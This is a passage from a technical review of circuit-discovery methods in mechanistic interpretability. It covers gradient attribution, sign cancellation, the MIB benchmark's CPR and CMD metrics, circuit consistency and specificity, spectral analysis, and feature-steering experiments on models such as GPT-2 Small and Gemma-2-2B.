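Cancellation of this kind would produce pairs of features with high influence but no effect in a real intervention. Ameisen and colleagues plotted influence against the effects of deleting features for three prompts and found relatively few such pairs, which is some evidence against widespread cancellation between features. This result doesn't rule out cancellation through attention patterns, because the graphs hold these fixed.

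High influence can still be a poor guide to which features to change. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried to make Gemma-2-2B give the capital of a different state from the one in the prompt. They suppressed features of the original state and amplified features of the new one. The swap succeeded for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states when they chose features based on responses to a set of related prompts. It succeeded for 4.2% when they chose the most influential features in the graphs, and for 0.7% when they chose features at random.

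In a smaller test with Dallas as the target, the influential features carried up to 2.9 times as much total influence as the features chosen by their responses. But they changed the answer for at most 6 of 49 source states, while the features chosen by their responses changed it for 40.

Missing signs could be part of the reason, since amplifying every influential feature strengthens those that oppose the answer as well as those that support it. But many influential features probably do something general, such as preparing the model to name a capital, and changing these would not select a particular city. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, but it does show that choosing features by their influence on one answer is a bad way to find those that distinguish it from another.

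### Keeping positive and negative paths apart

A score can avoid cancellation without discarding signs by recording two totals for each node. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) does this for ReLU networks with what it calls the Stopping Decomposition. Each activation $a_i$ becomes a pair of non-negative numbers, $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$, whose difference is the original activation. Each weight also splits into a positive part $W_{ij}^+$ and the size of its negative part, $W_{ij}^-$. Leaving out biases, the input to node $j$ is

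$$z_j^+ = \sum_i \left(W_{ij}^+ a_i^+ + W_{ij}^- a_i^-\right), \qquad z_j^- = \sum_i \left(W_{ij}^+ a_i^- + W_{ij}^- a_i^+\right).$$

A negative weight moves a contribution from one total to the other, and a second negative weight on the path moves it back. The node passes on both totals if $z_j^+$ is larger than $z_j^-$, and otherwise passes on zeros. The difference between the totals it passes on therefore equals its activation in the original network.

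In the example, the totals for $t$ are 11 and 10, and $r$ contributes 10 to each. Subtracting $r$'s two contributions gives its signed contribution, 0, and adding them gives its sum of absolute path products, 20. A researcher with both totals can keep $r$ in the graph and mark it as a node whose effects cancel. This resembles separating contributions by the sign of the target, except that it separates paths on the same input.

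The paper reaches this result by describing the backward pass as a game between two players, in which a negative weight passes the turn to the other player. At the game's equilibrium, the gradient with respect to an input equals the difference between two non-negative numbers, one for each player.

The positive and negative totals can both become enormous in a deep network. Suppose each layer computes $3x - 2x$ through two separate nodes, so the signal never changes. The absolute weight of the paths grows by a factor of 5 per layer. After ten layers, an input of 1 gives totals of 4,882,813 and 4,882,812. Their difference is still 1, so a ranking by either total would barely reflect the net effect. Normalising the edges, as Ameisen and colleagues do, prevents this growth but also discards the size of the contributions.

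A second game in the paper reproduces the αβ-rule of relevance propagation, which normalises positive and negative contributions separately. It multiplies the positive shares by $\alpha$ and the negative ones by $\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. If $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and the target's relevance is 1, the edges of +10, −10 and +1 receive

$$2 \times \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 1.82, \qquad -1, \qquad 2 \times \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 0.18.$$

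These shares still add up to 1 but are much smaller in magnitude than the 10, −10 and 1 of the basic rule. The rescaling also removes the exact cancellation. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the rule ignores negative contributions, and $r$ receives a share of 0.91 through $g$, even though $r$ has no effect on $t$. So a method can keep signs and conserve the output but still give credit to a node whose paths cancel.

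The experiments cover only image classifiers, so they do not test whether separate totals lead to better circuits in language models. In a vision transformer, a tuned version of the second game placed more of the attribution on the object in the image than any competing method, scoring 0.711 against 0.644 for the best alternative. This improvement came partly from the tuning, not just from separating the signs. Other relevance rules were better at identifying pixels whose removal changed the output.

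Scoring each path individually would avoid combining opposite effects. Brunello and colleagues tried this in their entry to the BlackboxNLP shared task, removing the effect of one complete path at a time, from the input embeddings to the logits. Arad and colleagues report that this entry had a CMD of 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, as good as any other method. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, its CMD was 0.57, not much better than a random circuit's 0.72, while edge-based methods reached 0.01 to 0.02.

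## How well the resulting graphs stand up to tests

A circuit can fail even if every edge in it has an accurate score, because the edges have to work together. Researchers therefore test whole circuits by intervening on the model. When a circuit fails, the cause may be the gradient score, the rule for selecting edges, the ablation used in the test, or the choice of nodes.

### Two measures of a circuit

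In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and two metrics, CPR and CMD. They observed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different goals: finding the parts that help a model do a task, and finding every part that affects the task, including those that make the model worse at it.

Both measures start from the same ratio,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

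The metric $m$ is the logit difference between the answers to the clean and contrast prompts. $N$ is the full model on the clean prompt, $C$ is the same model with activations from the contrast prompt everywhere outside the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with those activations everywhere. If $f = 1$, the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model.

The ratio depends on how many edges the circuit may keep, so the benchmark averages over circuit sizes. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, then

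$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

Suppose $f$ is 0.5 for the smaller half of the circuit sizes and 1.5 for the larger half. CPR is then 1 and CMD is 0.5, whereas circuits that match the model at every size have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts that support a behaviour and CMD for explaining everything the model does to produce it. This recommendation partly answers the complaint by Edin and colleagues that CMD penalises methods that find harmful edges. A full explanation has to include those edges, but a small circuit may include them before the helpful edges that offset them.

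In practice, the benchmark evaluates ten circuits, with 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and joins the results with straight lines. This gives small circuits very little weight. If circuits recovered nothing up to 2% of the edges and matched the model perfectly from 5% upwards, their CMD would be 0.034. Circuits that failed completely at every tested size below the full model would have a CMD of 0.75 and a CPR of 0.25.

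A method with a CMD of 0.03 can therefore still fail at circuit sizes small enough for a person to read. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, several gradient methods have a CMD of about 0.03, but in the earlier comparison with EAP-GP, circuits with 2.5% of the edges had a faithfulness of only 57–80%.

### How the methods ranked

The benchmark covers the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues compared gradient methods with direct patching of single edges and with a learned mask. The mask gives every edge a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts these numbers to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible.

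The table gives CMD followed by CPR for four combinations of task and model. A dash marks a missing result. The last row comes from the shared task that Arad and colleagues report, in which Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of three gradient methods and a learned mask.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 |
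|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 / – | 0.72 / – | 0.73 / – | 0.74 / – |
| Real patches of single edges | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 1.00 |
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.14 / 1.05 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.79 |
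| Node attribution patching | 0.38 / 0.28 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.38 | 0.32 / 1.69 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.27 / 0.76 | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.77 | 0.33 / 1.87 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 / – | 0.03 / – | 0.20 / – | – |
| Averaged scores | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 | – |

Among the original methods, EAP-IG with blended embeddings did best on average. Its advantage over ordinary edge attribution patching is much clearer for CPR than for CMD. Across eleven combinations of task and model, its CPR was always higher, but its CMD was lower in four, equal in four and higher in three. Averaging the slope therefore seems to help mainly in finding edges that improve performance. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since the test set for the multiple-choice task has only 50 questions.

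Patching each edge directly did best among the original methods in GPT-2 Small but much worse than the gradient methods in Qwen-2.5. Because this method measures each edge's effect directly, gradient error cannot explain the poor result. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because the patches took so long to run. They also point out that the effects of removing edges separately may not predict the effect of removing them together. Learning a mask takes many edges into account at once, but that method did not come first either.

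Another test suggests that the shortage of examples is not the whole explanation. The researchers trained a model to solve the indirect-object task with a known circuit, so they could check whether each method ranked the true edges above the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, EAP-IG with blended activations scored 0.81, the learned mask 0.74, edge attribution patching 0.73, and real patches 0.28. Noise from too few examples would pull a ranking towards chance, not far below it. Real patches must have systematically given the true edges lower scores than the irrelevant ones, perhaps because the ranking mishandled negative effects.

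Circuits of nodes usually scored badly, mostly because of how the benchmark measures size. It counts each node as all of its outgoing edges, so a circuit of nodes cannot be as sparse as a circuit of edges. But node methods had the highest CPR on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1.

Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the measure. The averaged scores did well on CPR, which suggests that the methods make partly different errors. The shared task did not compare running times, although averaging in a learned mask takes far more computation than a gradient score alone.

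### How the choice of ablation affects faithfulness

Critics object that faithfulness depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. When Mueller and colleagues tested edge attribution patching on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, its CMD was 0.03 with scores calculated from contrast activations, 0.29 with average activations, and 0.30 with constants optimised to do little harm. The benchmark also uses contrast activations to test the circuits, which gave the first method an advantage, so the result does not show that contrast activations find better circuits in general.

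The designers reply that the choice of ablation helps define the task. If the contrast prompt replaces a name with a randomly chosen one, the circuit has to explain why the model prefers the correct name to a random one, which is a different task from producing the name in the first place. They give every prompt a fixed contrast prompt so that all methods are tested on the same task. They also prefer contrast activations to zeros or averages because the model produces contrast activations on some input.

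The reply justifies using one ablation to compare methods, but a good score still applies only to that ablation. Although each contrast activation is realistic by itself, a model with clean activations inside the circuit and contrast activations outside it may be in a state that no prompt produces. Swapping everything outside the circuit at once also leaves most combinations untested, as with the small graph for "The princess lost" that failed under adversarial masks. To claim that a circuit works regardless of what the rest of the model does, a researcher needs to test several ablations.

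### Consistency across prompts and specificity to a task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests two properties that faithfulness does not measure. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same nodes appear in it across different prompts for one task. It is specific if removing it harms performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit does.

Researchers extracted circuits with EAP-IG and RelP from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consists of the nodes kept for at least half of its prompts.

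Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity was measured by setting a circuit's activations to zero and recording the loss of accuracy on 200 other prompts. The specificity gap is the loss from removing the task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing each of the other five.

| Nodes and method | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
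|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers are consistent but barely specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but inconsistent. This contrast appears with both methods, so the choice of nodes is more likely to cause it than either gradient score.

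For Gemma 2 2B, much of the result for heads and MLP layers follows from the node counts. The model has 208 heads and 26 MLP layers, so the top 10% contains 23 nodes. In the two Gemma models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the nodes in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP layers. If all 23 are MLP layers, any two circuits must share at least 20 of them, whatever the prompts or tasks, which makes high consistency and low specificity almost unavoidable.

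This also weakens one of the controls. Li and Subramani compared removing each circuit with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads and MLP layers from outside it. A circuit with 20 MLP layers leaves only six for the control, so a proper match seems impossible. The comparison is more convincing for circuits with more heads. Removing the circuit usually did more damage than removing the control, although the difference was small for Boolean logic.

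The overlap between circuits may be a property of the model itself. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP layers and three heads. One head mostly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant tokens whatever the task. Nodes that appeared in only one of two circuits were not reliably specific to that circuit's task. The exception was addition, where removing these nodes eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

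The low consistency of neuron circuits may come partly from the selection rule. Keeping 10% of neurons means almost 23,000 per prompt even in the model with the fewest, which has 229,376. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that about 200 neurons were enough for subject–verb agreement in a larger model. If these tasks also need only a few hundred, most neurons in each prompt's circuit barely matter, and their ranking could easily change from one prompt to the next.

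A consistency of 3.9% in this model would mean that the task's circuit contains about 900 to 1,800 neurons. Removing such circuits did large and specific damage on most tasks, so the recurring neurons include important ones, but removing the neuron circuit for the indirect-object task left accuracy unchanged. Neurons were still much less consistent than heads and MLP layers when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%, though that still leaves over 2,000 neurons.

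In Gemma-2-2B, circuits built from sparse features were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits and about as specific, with a gap of 28.3% of baseline accuracy compared with 29.7% for neurons. Sparse features may therefore be easier for a person to label without making the account of a task more stable.

Other results suggest that the scores themselves depend on the method. The scores that EAP-IG and RelP gave the same nodes had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Changing the method also changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for one task shared 23% of their combined heads and MLP layers, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

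This disagreement does not show which method is wrong, because the methods differ in more than how they handle nonlinear functions. EAP-IG averages gradients taken at points between the contrast and clean prompts, and lets them pass through attention patterns. Li and Subramani's version of RelP takes its gradient on the contrast prompt and holds the attention patterns constant, so its scores leave out effects that pass through them.

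EAP-IG's scores also vary with the sample of prompts, as the work on edge selection showed when it found that their signs were unstable. Averaging can make a ranking more stable, but it hides any real differences between prompts.

The choice of ablation made little difference to these results. When Li and Subramani replaced activations with their average over contrast prompts instead of zero, the accuracy losses correlated with the original ones at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP layers, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. The specificity gap for EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP layers was still only 1.6 points. Li and Subramani did not try swapping in each prompt's own contrast activations, which would have been closer to what the scores estimate. Their test also removes the circuit and keeps the rest of the model, so it doesn't show that the benchmark's test, which keeps the circuit and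 removes the rest, is equally robust to the choice of ablation.

### Finding circuits without contrast prompts

*Beyond Patching* uses spectral circuit analysis, a method meant to make circuits less dependent on the wording and choice of contrast prompts. The method compares gradients across paraphrases of the same prompt, taking them with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations. The researchers used 100 prompts per task, with five paraphrases each.

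The method has three steps:

1. Average the gradients over each prompt's paraphrases, which should reduce the effect of wording.
2. In each layer, treat the heads as one block and the MLP matrices as another. For each block, use singular value decomposition to find a few directions that together account for 95% of the squared size of the gradients.
3. Score each head or matrix by how much it takes part in these directions and by how well the gradients in its block agree.

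If $\bar g_i$ is the gradient for prompt $i$ in a block, the agreement is the length of the average direction,

$$\text{agreement} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\bar g_i}{\lVert \bar g_i \rVert} \right\rVert .$$

The agreement is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and near 0 if they cancel. Suppose a block has two units with one weight each, an agreement of 0.5, and a single main direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. The units' shares are the squares of these entries, 0.64 and 0.36. Multiplying them by the agreement gives scores of 0.32 and 0.18. For units with more than one weight, the method adds up the squares for all the retained directions and divides by the number of weights.

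The result measures something different from attribution patching. If a matrix computes $y = Wx$, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to its weights is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y}\,x^{\top}.$$

The score can be large even if $W$ currently contributes nothing, as long as the input is large and the loss is sensitive to the output. A high score therefore means that changing the weights would affect performance on the task, which is weaker evidence that the model uses their current values.

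The researchers compared spectral analysis with edge attribution patching, EAP-IG and EAP-IG with KL divergence on GPT-2 Small. They ranked the 144 attention heads by each method, patched the top heads, and measured the effect on the task. Spectral analysis did about as well as the other methods on the six tasks in the main comparison. On four of those tasks, it did better than all three other methods when the researchers patched up to ten heads. On the indirect-object task, the top ten heads from spectral analysis all belonged to the known circuit of 26 heads, as did the top ten from EAP-IG.

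Two simpler baselines used the same gradients without the decomposition. Ranking heads by the size of their gradients did about as well as chance, and ranking them by agreement alone was often no better. This is good evidence that the shared directions contain useful information. But *Beyond Patching* describes the patches as contrast into clean in one place and clean into contrast in another, and the earlier examples with redundant nodes show that the two can give different results.

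A ranking computed without contrast prompts can perform comparably to one that needs them, at least for attention heads in a small model. The ablation used to test the ranking still depends on contrast prompts, even though the score no longer does.

The researchers also found that nine units in the first three layers supported all twelve tasks. When they limited the residual stream to the directions associated with these units, the logit difference rose by 0.86 to 4.51, depending on the task. Two later heads supported the two number-comparison tasks but did little for most of the others. Single heads in GPT-2 Small can thus be fairly task-specific, and keeping the top 10% of all nodes may hide them among parts that every task needs.

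### Cooperating heads at high sparsity

The selection rule matters most when a circuit has to be very small. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) examines GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task with 94% of its edges removed. At this sparsity, edge attribution patching lost some of the S-inhibition heads. These heads stop the name-copying heads from picking the subject instead of the indirect object, so their effect depends on other heads.

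Gu and colleagues combined attribution patching with edge pruning, which learns a mask. They first used the gradient scores with a low threshold to discard edges that almost certainly did not matter. They then trained a mask on the remaining edges, starting from values based on those edges' gradient scores. The resulting circuit kept heads 3 and 9 in layer 7 and heads 6 and 10 in layer 8, all S-inhibition heads.

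| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 s |
| Edge pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 s |
| Both together | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 s |

The combination took 46% less time than edge pruning alone and found a circuit that was almost as good. It still took about 400 times as long as attribution patching, so the gradient scores shortened the search but didn't replace its slow part.

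Gu and colleagues attribute the loss of the heads to their low individual scores. The comparison does not include real patches of single edges, so it cannot show whether the gradient estimates were wrong or correctly reflected small individual effects. If the estimates were correct, the fault would lie in ranking edges separately and cutting the list too early. Gradients can detect at least some of these heads, since spectral analysis identified three of the same four as specific to the indirect-object task.

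With a lenient threshold, a head needs only a moderate score to reach the second stage, where the mask can account for cooperation between heads. A head with a score near zero would still be dropped. The study covers one task in one small model, and the researchers did not optimise the threshold, so it is unclear how lenient the first stage must be for other tasks or models.

### Interventions against matched random features

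If changing the features in a graph changes the model's answer, the graph may have identified the right features, or the intervention may have been strong enough to disrupt the model. Earlier interventions on transcoder graphs did not always rule out the second explanation. Birardi and Paulo included a control for it in their work on swapping state capitals.

Probe prompting starts from an attribution graph and checks how its features respond to a few related prompts. It groups features that respond to the same concept or promote the same word, such as "Texas" or "Austin". The control for each swap uses the same number of random features in each layer, all from outside these groups. Both sets get the same kind of suppression and amplification, and the attention patterns are free to change.

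The researchers repeated the experiment on three other kinds of question. The table shows how often the model produced the intended new answer.

| Question | Pairs | Features grouped by concept | Matched random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
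| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

In three of the four domains, the random features used as a control suppressed the original answer more than the chosen features did, but they rarely produced the intended new one. An experiment that measured only the loss of the original answer would therefore have made the random features look better. Redirecting the model to a particular answer is much stronger evidence that the features represent the intended concepts.

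The comparison still gives the grouped features some advantage. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of concept groups and reported the best, while the control had three random sets. Both the grouped features and the control could use different steering strengths. The extra attempts probably do not explain the difference between 72.8% and 0.7%, but they raise the success rates above what a researcher would get from a single intervention chosen in advance. Changing all three groups at once, the default, was the best choice for only 15% of the state pairs.

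In the smaller test with Dallas as the target, hand-labelled groups changed the answer for 38 of the 49 source states, and automatic groups changed it for 40. Random features never changed it. Automatic grouping therefore worked about as well as human grouping, at least for the one graph that people had labelled.

The most influential features did poorly in the same experiments. This suggests a problem with the rule used to select them, since a feature's gradient score may be accurate even if the feature does not distinguish one answer from another.

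The results support the concept groups more than the graph. The method uses the graph to choose candidate features and then groups them by how they respond to other prompts, but it never tests the individual edges. A control using features that respond to the same concepts but do not appear in the graph would show whether the attribution scores improved the choice of features.
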